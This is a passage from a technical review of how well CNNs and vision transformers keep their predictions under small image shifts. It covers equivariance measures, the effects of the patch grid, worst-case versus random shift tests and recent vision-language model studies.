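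CNNs are usually stable on ordinary photographs. Azulay and Weiss attribute much of this stability to the training pictures; neither blurring nor convolution explains it. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame with them. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, appear as centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit such pictures by learning invariance over a narrow range of positions and sizes.

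Azulay and Weiss ranked 1,000 validation pictures by their similarity to the ten nearest training pictures. A one-pixel crop-shift almost never changed the predicted label for the most typical pictures, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. The three CNNs tested had almost the same failure rates at each level of typicality, and the blurred networks showed the same pattern, with failure rates of up to 20% on atypical pictures. If learned stability depends this much on the data, a ViT trained on similar data might acquire it too.

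### Local equivariance error

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested this possibility on a large scale. They chose a measure that would register aliasing, which tests with whole-pixel shifts can miss in individual layers. The Lie derivative, a tool from geometry, gives the rate at which a function departs from equivariance as a transformation begins. Let $T_t$ shift a picture by a distance $t$, measured as a fraction of its width. Then

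$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T_t^{-1}f(T_t x) - f(x)}{t}.$$

To find $\mathcal{L}f(x)$, we shift the picture slightly, run it through the network, shift the output back, subtract the output for the unmoved picture and divide by the size of the shift. If the output is a list of class probabilities, there is nothing to shift back, and $\mathcal{L}f(x)$ is the rate at which the probabilities change as the picture starts to move. A function is perfectly equivariant, even under large shifts, exactly when this derivative is zero on every input.

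The local equivariance error (LEE) averages the squared length of this vector over pictures and divides by the number of outputs, $K$:

$$\mathrm{LEE}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\frac{\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x)\rVert^2}{K}.$$

Software for training networks can compute the derivative exactly, so the tester does not need to choose a step size. Bilinear interpolation supplies the values between pixels, and mirrored pixels fill the edges.

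Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 pretrained classifiers from a public library. These included CNNs ranging from early ones such as VGG to EfficientNets, plain ViTs, hybrids such as Swin and Twins, and "mixers", which cut the image into patches as a ViT does but replace attention with small fully connected networks. The models differed in size, training recipe and amount of training data.

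Gruver and colleagues found that translation error fell steadily as accuracy rose. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between CNNs, ViTs and mixers, and some transformers had smaller errors than CNNs. The result did not depend entirely on tiny shifts, since the trends were similar when they measured label consistency under a shift of 10 whole pixels and the change in output under random shifts of up to 5 pixels.

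### Which layers cause the error

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so it can divide a network's total error among its layers. For a layer $h$ followed by the rest of the network $f$,

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df|_{h(x)}\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x).$$

The first term is the error that the later layers add. The second is the error of $h$, enlarged or reduced by the sensitivity $df$ of the later layers. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term per layer. Gruver and colleagues plotted the length of each term. These lengths can add up to more than the total error, because errors in opposite directions cancel, so the plots show each layer's share only roughly.

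In CNNs, most of the error came from downsampling and non-linearities. In ViTs and mixers, the largest single source was the patch embedding, and normalisation, the per-token networks and attention contributed the rest in about equal parts. These results support the claim that the patch grid is the weakest point of ViTs, but they contradict the conclusion that ViTs are fragile, because their total error is no larger than that of an equally accurate CNN, whose errors come from several smaller reductions in resolution.

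Gruver and colleagues also derive how much error aliasing alone produces. In one dimension, let $H_n$ be the strength of the wave that completes $n$ cycles across the picture, and let $\mathrm{Alias}(n)$ be the frequency at which this wave appears after sampling. For a shift at speed $v$, the squared error is

$$(2\pi v)^2\sum_n H_n^2\,\big(\mathrm{Alias}(n)-n\big)^2.$$

If a layer reduces a row from 224 to 112 positions, the finest wave it can represent has 56 cycles. A wave with 50 cycles keeps its frequency and adds nothing to the error, but one with 60 cycles reappears as a wave of 52 cycles running the other way and adds to the error in proportion to its squared strength. A network can therefore reduce this error without changing its design, by learning filters that let less fine detail through to the layers that skip positions.

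### Size, data and training recipe against blurring

Gruver and colleagues then compared Zhang's blur with changes that keep the design the same. The blur lowered the error of a ResNet-50. Larger models within the same family also had lower errors, for EfficientNet, a CNN, and for XCiT, a transformer whose attention mixes channels instead of positions. More training data reduced the error of a large mixer. For ResNeXt-50, which is similar to ResNet-50, an improved training recipe and pre-training on a much larger collection of images each reduced the error compared with standard training.

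They conclude that scale and training matter much more than the blur. The evidence for ResNeXt-50 is weaker, since they describe its gains as about equal to those from blurring. The improved recipe relied heavily on two methods that blend pairs of training pictures, which have no obvious connection to shifts. The comparisons also cover only a handful of published models, most of which became more accurate along with the change, so they can't separate an effect on stability from a general improvement in the classifier.

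Learned stability was also weaker on ImageNet test pictures than on training pictures, and weaker still on data unlike ImageNet, such as microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The gap was similar for CNNs and ViTs, so a convolutional design gave no extra protection on unfamiliar data, where one might expect a built-in property to help most. These results agree with Azulay and Weiss's finding that CNNs are stable mainly on pictures like those in their training set, and extend it to transformers.

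### Moving the crop on fine-tuned models

The 2021 crop test in *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* measured ordinary accuracy. The paper fine-tuned four pretrained CNNs (ResNet-50, a wider ResNet, ResNeXt-50 and EfficientNetV2-L) and two transformers (ViT-L and Swin-L) with the same recipe on two datasets that require fine distinctions, one of car models and one of dog breeds.

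For the dog breeds, the paper plotted each model's accuracy on the centre crop against its accuracy after the largest shift, 16 pixels, and drew a line through the four CNNs. A transformer below the line would lose more accuracy under the shift than a CNN with the same centre-crop accuracy. The transformers lay close to the line or slightly above it, and the shift hardly changed the ranking of the models.

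This is weaker evidence than the 410 models, because a line through four points could easily fit by chance. The 16-pixel shift also favours the ViT, because shifting by a whole patch preserves the contents of the tokens except at the picture's edge. For a CNN with a total stride of 32, the same shift is half a stride, which is as far from alignment as a shift can be. But accuracy also dropped little at the smaller shifts, so alignment cannot explain the whole result.

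The paper attributes any difference between the models to their architecture, since all six were fine-tuned the same way. But their pre-training differed, and the paper links the ViT weights to a dataset of 300 million images. It also reports that DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but different pre-training, handled contrast changes better after fine-tuning. Pre-training can therefore affect robustness even when the architecture is the same, and it might explain part of ViT's good result under shifts.

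### Averages and the worst case

Local equivariance error (LEE) measures error under infinitesimally small transformations, averaged over images. The check with 10-pixel shifts is also an average, so both measures can hide worst-case failures.

Michaeli and Soudry used unmodified XCiT models as baselines. The smallest, XCiT-Nano, kept its label under 83.7% of random circular shifts, and the larger XCiT-Small under 91.4%. When an adversary could choose the worst whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels along each axis, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for XCiT-Nano and from 82.0% to 70.9% for XCiT-Small. The larger model was more stable by both measures, in line with the trend that Gruver and colleagues found, but it still lost 11 points, more than its average consistency would suggest. Comparing averages therefore cannot rule out that one family loses more accuracy to the worst shift than the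 other. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this directly with a grid search on both families.

LEE also depends on a network's confidence, because it is measured on probabilities. When a probability $p$ depends on a score through the softmax function, its sensitivity to that score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 for $p = 0.99$. A confident network therefore has a much smaller LEE than a less confident one whose scores move by the same amount. Confidence could explain part of the link between accuracy and LEE, although the check on labels, which ignores small changes in the probabilities, makes it unlikely that confidence explains all of it.

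Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, raise a more basic objection. LEE requires the tester to specify how a layer's output should change when the input moves, so a wrong assumption produces a wrong score. In their test on rotated point clouds, a network with exact rotation equivariance got the worst score of the four networks tested, while an untrained network got the best because its output barely changed with the input. The assumption is sound for class probabilities under small shifts, since the probabilities should stay the same. The objection therefore weakens the comparison of 410 models less than it weakens the division of the error among hidden layers, where no one has prescribed how the features should transform.

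### Differences inside the networks

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) found that four pretrained CNNs were more equivariant to shifts than a ViT and a mixer in the early and middle layers. They shifted each of 2,000 ImageNet validation images diagonally by 1 to 32 pixels, then calculated the correlation between the shifted image's feature maps and the original image's feature maps shifted by the corresponding amount.

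This need not contradict the equal stability of the outputs. Bruintjes and colleagues found an almost perfect rank correlation between accuracy and translation equivariance in the final layer, but only some correlation in the early and middle layers. The patch grid may affect a ViT's features through much of the network, with the effect cancelling out towards the end. However, the study covered only six models, so it is weak evidence about either family as a whole.

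CNNs also lose some equivariance in their deeper layers. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) slightly shifted, rotated and rescaled the input to a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. Their equivariance score, which is 1 for a layer that preserves all spatial information, was about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth. Their invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data. They report that transformers follow a different pattern, so comparing the two at a single depth may reveal more about where each network loses spatial detail than about how stable its labels are.

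### Equal accuracy at unequal cost

Gruver and colleagues compare models of equal accuracy, which may differ in size and training data. The original ViTs overtook ResNets only when trained on datasets far larger than ImageNet. If a ViT needs ten times the data to match a CNN's accuracy, equal stability at that accuracy is of little help to someone who has only the smaller dataset. Trained on the same data as the CNN, the ViT would be less accurate and, by the trend across the 410 models, also less stable. Ding and colleagues' plain ViTs fit this pattern, as they were less accurate and less consistent than the hybrid Twins.

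The larger study found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small one. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, ConvNeXt's convolution was slightly more consistent than Swin's attention at almost the same accuracy. A gap that small could easily go undetected among hundreds of models with different training recipes. The larger study's transformer group also mixes plain ViTs with hybrids that reduce their feature maps in steps, so the hybrids' results could obscure a weakness specific to plain ViTs.

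The 410 models all date from 2022 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. For the models it covers, the study gives strong evidence that accuracy predicts average stability under small shifts better than the choice between convolution and attention does. It gives much weaker evidence that the two families are equally stable when trained on the same data, or when an adversary picks the shift.

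## How the ranking depends on the kind of shift and the score

The evidence that ViTs are fragile and the evidence that they are at least as stable as CNNs come from different tests. Shifman and Weiss ranked a plain ViT below two CNNs by comparing each network's internal vectors before and after moving the crop. Gruver and colleagues averaged the change in class probabilities under infinitesimal shifts and found that trained ViTs are often more equivariant than trained CNNs. Both results can be right because a network may be stable by one measure and unstable by another.

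Two other studies compare the families by moving an object or a small picture within a larger frame. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-Score*, cut 614 objects out of photographs, pasted them onto plain backgrounds and moved each object while keeping the background fixed. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, trained networks on small CIFAR photographs with a border added, then moved the photographs within the border. The table compares these protocols with those of the other main studies.

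| Study | Shift and range | Border | Score | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azulay and Weiss, 2018 | 1 pixel | Crop, black canvas or canvas filled from nearby pixels | Share of labels that change | Six CNNs | ImageNet |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | Shifts up to a tenth of the width, rotations up to 30° | Black | Average and worst-case accuracy | CNNs | MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet |
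| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021 | 81 shifts up to 16 pixels, each with 31 rotations up to 30° | Black | Worst-case accuracy | ViTs with 16- and 32-pixel patches, ResNets | 1.3, 12.8 or 300 million pictures, then ImageNet |
| *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, 2021 | Diagonal crop-shift up to 16 pixels | Real picture content | Average accuracy | Four CNNs, ViT-L, Swin-L | Public pre-trained weights, then cars or dogs |
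| Yung and colleagues, 2021 | Object moved to 441 places across the picture | Background stays | Accuracy as a share of the best place | ViTs, ResNets, CLIP | Same sets for each ViT and ResNet pair |
| Gruver and colleagues, 2022 | Infinitesimal | Mirrored pixels | Average rate of change in probabilities | 410 classifiers | Varies |
| Gunasekar, 2022 | Up to 8 pixels each way on 32-pixel pictures | Average colour of the training set | Average accuracy | ResNet-18, a ViT variant, a mixer | CIFAR, from scratch |
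| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | Up to 15 pixels | None (circular shift) | Consistency, accuracy under the worst of 30 shifts | Two plain ViTs, Twins | ImageNet, from scratch |
| Shifman and Weiss, 2024 | Crop-shift up to 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels | Real picture content | Random and worst-case consistency of label or internal vector | Plain ViT, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 | ImageNet or far larger sets |
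| Michaeli and Soudry, 2025 | Crop-shift up to 6 pixels, fractional shift up to 1 pixel | Real picture content | Worst-case accuracy | ViT-Base, Swin-T, CvT-13, XCiT-Small | Public weights, except XCiT |

Only two studies, Bhojanapalli et al. and Shifman and Weiss, let an adversary choose the shift for both plain ViTs and CNNs. They reached different conclusions, but their tests also differed. Bhojanapalli et al. rotated and shifted pictures over a black background and measured accuracy, while Shifman and Weiss moved a crop and scored the plain ViT only on its internal vector.

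### Four transformers under two kinds of shift

Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 comparison best isolates the effect of the kind of shift, because it uses the same models and score for both kinds. They tested ViT-Base, a plain ViT with 86 million parameters, and three hybrids that borrow from CNNs: Swin-T (28 million), CvT-13 (20 million) and an unmodified XCiT-Small (26 million). They measured worst-case accuracy over shifts of up to six steps along each axis. A step was one whole pixel of crop-shift in one test and a sixth of a pixel, with bilinear interpolation, in the other.

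The plain ViT lost the most accuracy under crop-shifts. It did better than all three hybrids under fractional shifts, a result Michaeli and Soudry call surprising.

The difference in shift distance may explain part of the reversal. Six steps move the picture six pixels in the crop test but only one pixel in the fractional test. Crop-shifts of up to six pixels each way cover 13 of the 16 possible positions of the patch grid along each axis. The bilinear interpolation in the fractional test also blurs the picture. A half-pixel shift averages neighbouring pixels, so a row of alternating black and white pixels turns uniformly grey. The fractional test therefore also measures robustness to slight blur, and the plain ViT may be more robust to it.

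ViT-Base is also three to four times as large as the hybrids. Larger models tend to be more stable, so its size may partly explain its good result under fractional shifts, while its poor result under crop-shifts came despite this advantage. The comparison includes no CNN, so it cannot show whether a plain ViT is more fragile than a CNN under either kind of shift.

### Borders as a cue

A border can change the label by itself. After a one-pixel shift, ResNet-50 and the two other PyTorch networks that Azulay and Weiss tested changed their labels far more often on a black canvas than in the crop test. The border may also affect the ranking. ResNet-50 had the lowest rate of label changes of the three in the crop test and the highest on the canvas, although with 1,000 pictures, differences of one or two percentage points could be due to chance.

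The effect of a border can reverse between data sets. The large black canvas that Engstrom and colleagues used raised accuracy under the worst shift from 66.2% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 60.4% to 28.0% on ImageNet. They also tried filling the gaps with mirrored pixels. Networks trained with black borders and tested with mirrored ones, or vice versa, lost much of their accuracy, while networks trained on a random mix did about as well as the better of the two.

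Gunasekar therefore objects to tests that add a border only at test time, because the network then has to handle an unfamiliar kind of image as well as a shift. Gunasekar used the same border in training and testing. Azulay and Weiss anticipated this objection, arguing that a fully invariant classifier would give the same answer for any pattern wherever it lies, even one absent from its training set. Their test is thus a fair check for full invariance, but a poor way to estimate how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs.

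Most CNNs also create borders internally by surrounding each feature map with zeros so that filters can be applied at the edges. Yung and colleagues suggest this padding as one reason why their ViTs kept much more of their accuracy than ResNets when the object was near the edge of the picture. This advantage would raise a ViT's score in any test that moves objects outwards, even though it is unrelated to strides or patches.

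Crop-shifts avoid artificial borders but may cut off the object. Shifman and Weiss therefore used only pictures whose object appears in every possible crop.

### Whole-pixel shifts

A test with whole-pixel shifts can miss errors that non-linear layers cause. Suppose a feature row is −1 1 −1 1 and the next layer sets negative values to zero. The output is 0 1 0 1, which averages 0.5. If the row is first shifted circularly by one pixel, the output is 1 0 1 0, with the same average. A half-pixel shift with linear interpolation turns the row into 0 0 0 0 before the non-linear layer, so the output averages 0.

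Michaeli and Soudry built a version of XCiT-Nano that chooses its sampling positions based on each image. Its predicted label stayed the same under every whole-pixel circular shift but under only 87.5% of half-pixel shifts, compared with 83.7% and 82.0% for the original. Its lead over the original was therefore about 16 percentage points for whole-pixel shifts but less than 6 for half-pixel shifts.

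Even a test with half-pixel shifts can be lenient. The redesigned network gives the same output for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 half-pixel shifts in the worst-case test amount to only four distinct cases: no offset, or a half-pixel offset horizontally, vertically, or in both directions. Michaeli and Soudry expect its accuracy to fall further under shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

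Cameras constantly produce fractional shifts. *Alias-Free Convnets* gives the example of someone who tries to fool a face scanner by moving slowly until it reports a match. Gunasekar's test also includes fractional shifts, because it enlarges the bordered picture from 48 to 224 pixels, so a move of one original pixel becomes 4⅔ pixels at the network's input. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' test uses only shifts that are multiples of four pixels, but its rotations add fractional movement.

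### Accuracy on unmoved pictures

If leaving the image unmoved is one of the allowed movements, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. A more accurate network may therefore have higher worst-case accuracy even if it loses more under shifts. Dividing worst-case accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under every allowed movement, which may rank the networks differently.

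Two ImageNet networks from Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this. The one trained on randomly shifted and rotated images had almost the same worst-case accuracy as the standard network, but its ordinary accuracy was ten points lower. It therefore kept 50% of its correct labels under the worst shift and rotation, while the standard network kept only 41%.

This share is also biased, because a weak network may label only the easiest pictures correctly, and these are probably the most stable. Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids the problem. Yung and colleagues paired each ViT with a ResNet of similar ImageNet accuracy, and they also expressed accuracy at each place as a percentage of the model's best. The 2021 crop test used a trend line through its CNNs for the same purpose.

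More accurate models tend to be more stable, but not always. Yung and colleagues also compared CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, with a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was more than ten points higher. CLIP still seemed more robust to changes in the object's position.

### Labels and internal vectors

A stable internal vector guarantees a stable label, but the label can also stay the same when the vector changes. Gunasekar gives the extreme example of a network that has learned a separate cat detector for every position. It would label shifted cats correctly, so its score on his accuracy test would not suffer, even though its internal vector would change completely with each shift.

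Shifman and Weiss compared ResNet-50 with OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion captioned images, on two tests. When an adversary could move the crop by up to nine pixels, ResNet-50 kept 69.8% of its labels and OpenCLIP kept 65.3%. In the nearest-neighbour test, which compares internal vectors, OpenCLIP scored 22.2% and ResNet-50 scored 10.4%.

Accuracy probably contributes to this reversal. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of the pictures correctly and OpenCLIP 69.3%, and Shifman and Weiss note that higher accuracy makes a model's labels more stable. ResNet-50's labels also came from a trained final layer, while OpenCLIP's came from the most similar labelled pictures, so a label score reflects the classifier as well as the network beneath it.

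### How random and worst-case scores diverge

Let $p$ be the share of allowed shifts that change a given picture's label. Consistency is the average of $1-p$ over all pictures. If an adversary tries $k$ shifts at random, the picture keeps its label with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p)^k\big].$$

As $k$ grows, this falls towards the share of pictures with $p=0$, which is the worst-case consistency. A picture that fails under 2% of shifts has a 98% chance of passing one random shift, an 82% chance of passing ten and a 13% chance of passing a hundred.

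The table gives label consistency in per cent from Shifman and Weiss's crop-shift test. The number of shifts excludes the unmoved crop.

| Largest shift | Number of shifts | ResNet-50, random | OpenCLIP, random | ResNet-50, worst case | OpenCLIP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 8 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| 3 pixels | 48 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| 5 pixels | 120 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
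| 9 pixels | 360 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 69.8 | 65.3 |

From one pixel to nine, ResNet-50's random score fell by 3 points and its worst-case score by 17. The failures must be concentrated on a minority of pictures, because if every picture had an independent 8.4% chance of failing on each shift, almost none would pass all 360, whereas 70% did. At nine pixels, the two models are about one point apart on the random score and more than four points apart on the worst-case score, so testing with random shifts alone could easily fail to reveal the difference.

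Accuracy under random shifts and accuracy under the worst shift can rank two models in opposite orders if one fails on a few shifts of many pictures and the other fails on many shifts of a few pictures. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a CNN trained without random crops classified 82.0% of randomly shifted pictures correctly, compared with 78.2% for a CNN trained to resist tiny pixel changes. Under the worst shift, the first scored 46.1% and the second 59.0%. A larger set of shifts makes such a reversal more likely, because an adversary with more attempts finds more of the rare failures.

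Some scores lie between random and worst-case. For most of their worst-of-30 tests, Ding and colleagues chose one shift for a whole batch of 64 pictures. The worst shift for the batch is not the worst for every picture in it, so this attack is weaker than one that chooses a shift for each picture. They repeated the test on 2,000 pictures with a batch size of one, which gives each picture its own worst shift.

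### What a fair test would hold fixed

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier studies for comparing small CNNs with much larger transformers and for training the two families differently. They instead compared DeiT-S (22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (25 million), training both for 100 epochs to ImageNet accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%.

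Bai and colleagues did not test shifts, but one of their experiments shows how much training can matter. When an attacker covered up to a tenth of the picture with textured patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 had not. After ResNet-50 trained with two of the same augmentation methods, its accuracy under the attack rose to 52.4%. Bai and colleagues also criticized comparisons between models of different sizes, but this applies less to Bhojanapalli and colleagues' shift test, which included ResNets of up to 965 million parameters.

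The choice of CNN matters too. Yung and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 that normalises each image's feature maps separately was more robust to changes in the object's position than the usual version, which normalises them using statistics from the training batches.

A fair test of small shifts would compare models matched in size, accuracy, training data and augmentation, and would use the same border in training and testing. It would apply the same whole-pixel and fractional shifts to every model, over a range that covers a full patch and a CNN's full stride. It would report random and worst-case scores for both the label and the internal vector.

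No study in the table meets all these conditions. Hu and colleagues came close on size and training by changing only the operator in a shared network, but they didn't include a plain ViT, and their score uses random shifts. Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 test appears to be the most recent comparison of unmodified models, and no one seems to have repeated it with a CNN or with models from 2026.

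## How much of the fragility comes from the patch grid

If the patch grid causes much of a ViT's fragility, a coarser grid should make the ViT more fragile. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspected that large, non-overlapping patches would make ViTs more sensitive to shifts smaller than a patch, so they attacked ViTs of two patch sizes and compared them with ResNets.

### Patches of 16 and 32 pixels

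The ViTs came in two main sizes, ViT-B (86 million parameters) and ViT-L (307 million), each with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. The five ResNets had between 23 and 965 million parameters. Each model came in three versions, which were pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and finished their training on ImageNet.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues resized 1,000 validation images to 384 by 384 pixels without cropping. They shifted each image by −16 to 16 pixels along each axis in steps of four, and rotated it by −30 to 30 degrees in steps of two. This gave 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 versions of each image, compared with 775 in the grid of Engstrom and colleagues, who tried five shifts per axis. They used bilinear interpolation for values between pixels, filled the gaps with black, and measured worst-case accuracy.

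Both families lost accuracy. ViTs with 16-pixel patches that matched a ResNet on unmoved images mostly stayed close to it under the worst movement. ViTs with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets. The paper shows these scores only in a plot, so the ranking is more reliable than an exact estimate of the gap.

The result is consistent with the argument that one abrupt reduction in resolution does more harm than several gradual ones. A ResNet's final map has one position for every 32 pixels along each side, the same spacing as a ViT with 32-pixel patches, but the ResNet reaches it gradually. The ResNets lost less than these ViTs, and a ViT needed 16-pixel patches to match them.

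### What else changes with the patch size

Changing the patch size changes more than the position of the grid. A 384-pixel picture gives 576 tokens with 16-pixel patches and 144 with 32-pixel patches. The finer model therefore compares 16 times as many pairs of tokens in every attention layer and does far more computation, even though the two models have nearly the same number of parameters. The coarser model also loses more detail at the start, because ViT-B compresses the 3,072 colour values in a 32-pixel patch into a token of 768 entries, while a 16-pixel patch contains exactly 768 values.

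The coarser models were also less accurate before any movement. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy on unmoved pictures, in per cent.

| Pre-training pictures | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| 12.8 million | 84.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| 300 million | 84.1 | 80.7 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

Less accurate models tend to be less stable, so part of the extra loss may not come from the grid. But on the 1,000 test pictures, ViT-L/32 with the largest pre-training set scored 86.7% before the attack, and the largest ResNet with the same pre-training scored 86.1%. If the general finding holds for this pair, accuracy before the attack can't explain the extra loss.

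Patch size affects what a model relies on as well as how well it performs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested the models on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. With the largest pre-training set, ViT-B/32, which has the larger patches, chose the shape's label for 59.0% of the pictures and ViT-B/16 for 50.3%.

Rotation is a larger complication because 2,430 of the 2,511 versions include one, which mixes pixels across the whole picture and leaves almost no token intact in any model. Engstrom and colleagues found that the worst rotation did more damage to an ImageNet CNN than the worst shift. The extra loss of the 32-pixel models may thus come largely from rotations, but checking this would require a separate score for shifts.

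The shifts themselves were also harder on the coarser grid. Steps of four pixels put a 16-pixel grid in 16 different positions relative to the picture, and a 32-pixel grid in 64. Without rotation, the adversary therefore had four times as many distinct sets of tokens to choose from when attacking a 32-pixel model. Having more possible positions is a disadvantage of large patches, but it is separate from the claim that each misalignment does more harm.

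### Shifts by a whole patch and by part of a patch

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and varies only the shift length. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues proved that a circular shift by whole patches changes only the tokens' positions, while any other shift also changes their contents.

Moving the crop by a whole number of patches leaves the contents of most tokens unchanged. If a model has 16-pixel patches and the crop of a 224-pixel picture moves sideways by 16 pixels, 182 of the 196 tokens keep their contents and move one place, and 14 new tokens enter at the edge. A shift of 15 or 17 pixels produces almost the same picture but changes the contents of all 196 tokens. If a model's score recovers at 16 and 32 pixels and drops on either side, the drops come from the changed token contents. If the score falls smoothly through 16 pixels, the more likely causes are the new positions, the new material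 at the edge, or the distance the object has moved. The comparison has to be between neighbouring shifts, because a shift of 16 pixels brings in more new material than a shift of three.

CNNs show the same kind of pattern. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that accuracy rose and fell as the digit moved, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width. A ResNet's strides multiply, so its pattern should be more complicated. For example, a shift of 16 pixels lines up with its first four reductions but not with the last.

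Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, circularly shifted pictures and measured how accurately three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B) answered questions about text in them. Some of the pictures were ordinary photographs, and others contained pixel changes, too faint for people to notice, that an attacker had fitted to the model.

The grid had a strong effect on the attacked pictures. Most shifts that were not multiples of the patch width restored much of the accuracy, but it dropped again at one and two patch widths. In one example with LLaVA, whose encoder has 14-pixel patches, a shift of three pixels brought back the correct answer and a shift of 14 did not. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* reports a similar pattern for patch attacks on DeiT, which still worked after a shift of a whole patch but not after a shift of one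 pixel. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had also found that the faint changes that fool a ViT line up with its patch boundaries, whereas those that fool a ResNet have no such structure.

On the ordinary pictures, accuracy stayed fairly stable at every shift, whether or not it was a multiple of the patch width. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues applied a random circular shift, rotation or rescaling to each picture. LLaVA's accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 10.9% to 40.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 48.6% to 46.8%. Moving the grid thus badly disrupted the patterns fitted to it but had little effect on natural ones.

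A model's accuracy can stay stable under shifts while its individual answers change, because a shift can correct one answer and spoil another. Ding and colleagues found that random shifts lowered the accuracy of plain ViTs by less than a percentage point but changed about one predicted label in seven. No one appears to have published the decisive plot, which would compare the label consistency of a plain ViT and a CNN on ordinary photographs at every shift from zero to two patch widths.

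Another experiment suggests that ViTs tolerate changes of position better than changes of content. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) cut pictures into square blocks, shuffled the blocks and tested whether a ViT with 16-pixel patches could still label the pictures. Each 32-pixel block contained four whole patches, so shuffling moved the tokens without altering them, and the ViT labelled 57.8% of the pictures correctly. With 24-pixel blocks, which cut across the patches, it scored 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar CNN. The smaller blocks also break up the object more, so alignment with the patches may explain only part of the difference between the ViT's two scores. Still, a ViT that labels more than half of the shuffled pictures correctly should have little trouble when all its tokens move one place to the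 left.

In hybrids, shift length also affects consistency for reasons other than the first patch grid. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 pixels and measured consistency under random circular shifts. Swin-T's consistency was 92.0% for shifts of up to 56 pixels and 88.1% for shifts of up to 224 pixels. Swin's first patches are four pixels wide, so both ranges cover every position of that grid many times. The roughly four-point drop must come from other parts of the network, such as the attention windows, the later merging of patches or the position embeddings. MViTv2-T, another hybrid, lost only 1.3 points over the same ranges.

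### Small details at patch boundaries

In natural pictures, the patch grid affects the smallest details most. In the coloured-cell test of *Grid2Matrix*, probes recovered the colour of every cell from the encoders of InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B when the image had 32 cells a side. With 48 cells a side, they recovered 98.8% of the cells from InternVL's encoder and 72.3% from Qwen's. With 64 a side, they recovered 69.3% and 54.8%. Guessing among the three colours would give 33%.

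Accuracy peaked at 32 and 48 cells a side, but 64 scored below some nearby sizes, such as 62 and 65, even though it fits the patches exactly. *Grid2Matrix* explains this by sorting the cells by position. Along each axis, a cell can lie inside a patch, touch a boundary from within, or straddle one. The probes did best on cells inside a patch along both axes and worst on cells that straddled boundaries along both. With 64 cells a side, each patch contains two by two cells, so every cell touches a boundary along both axes. With 65, some cells straddle boundaries, but others lie inside a patch and raise the average.

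Alignment can also remove information. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models count the cells of a coloured grid less accurately when the cell width is a multiple of the patch size, because the edges between cells then fall between patches. Whether alignment helps therefore depends on if the task needs the colour inside a cell or the edge around it.

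Shifting a photograph slightly changes which details are split between patches. This could change the predicted label when it depends on a detail about the size of a patch, such as the markings that distinguish two breeds of bird. Most ImageNet objects cover dozens of patches, so losing a few details should matter less.

Training can also make up for much of the loss. The encoder in InternVL3.5-8B began as a general-purpose model, and its developers then trained it further as part of the vision-language model. With 48 cells a side, the probes recovered 70.9% of cells from the original encoder and 98.8% after further training. The boundaries cut the same cells in both cases, so the grid alone does not determine how much detail survives.

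Some errors were unrelated to boundaries. Each encoder had weak spots where the probes often failed, and these stayed in the same places whatever the number of cells or colours. A shift by a whole patch could therefore still cause errors by moving an important detail into a weak spot, even though its token's contents stay the same.

### Averaging over positions of the grid

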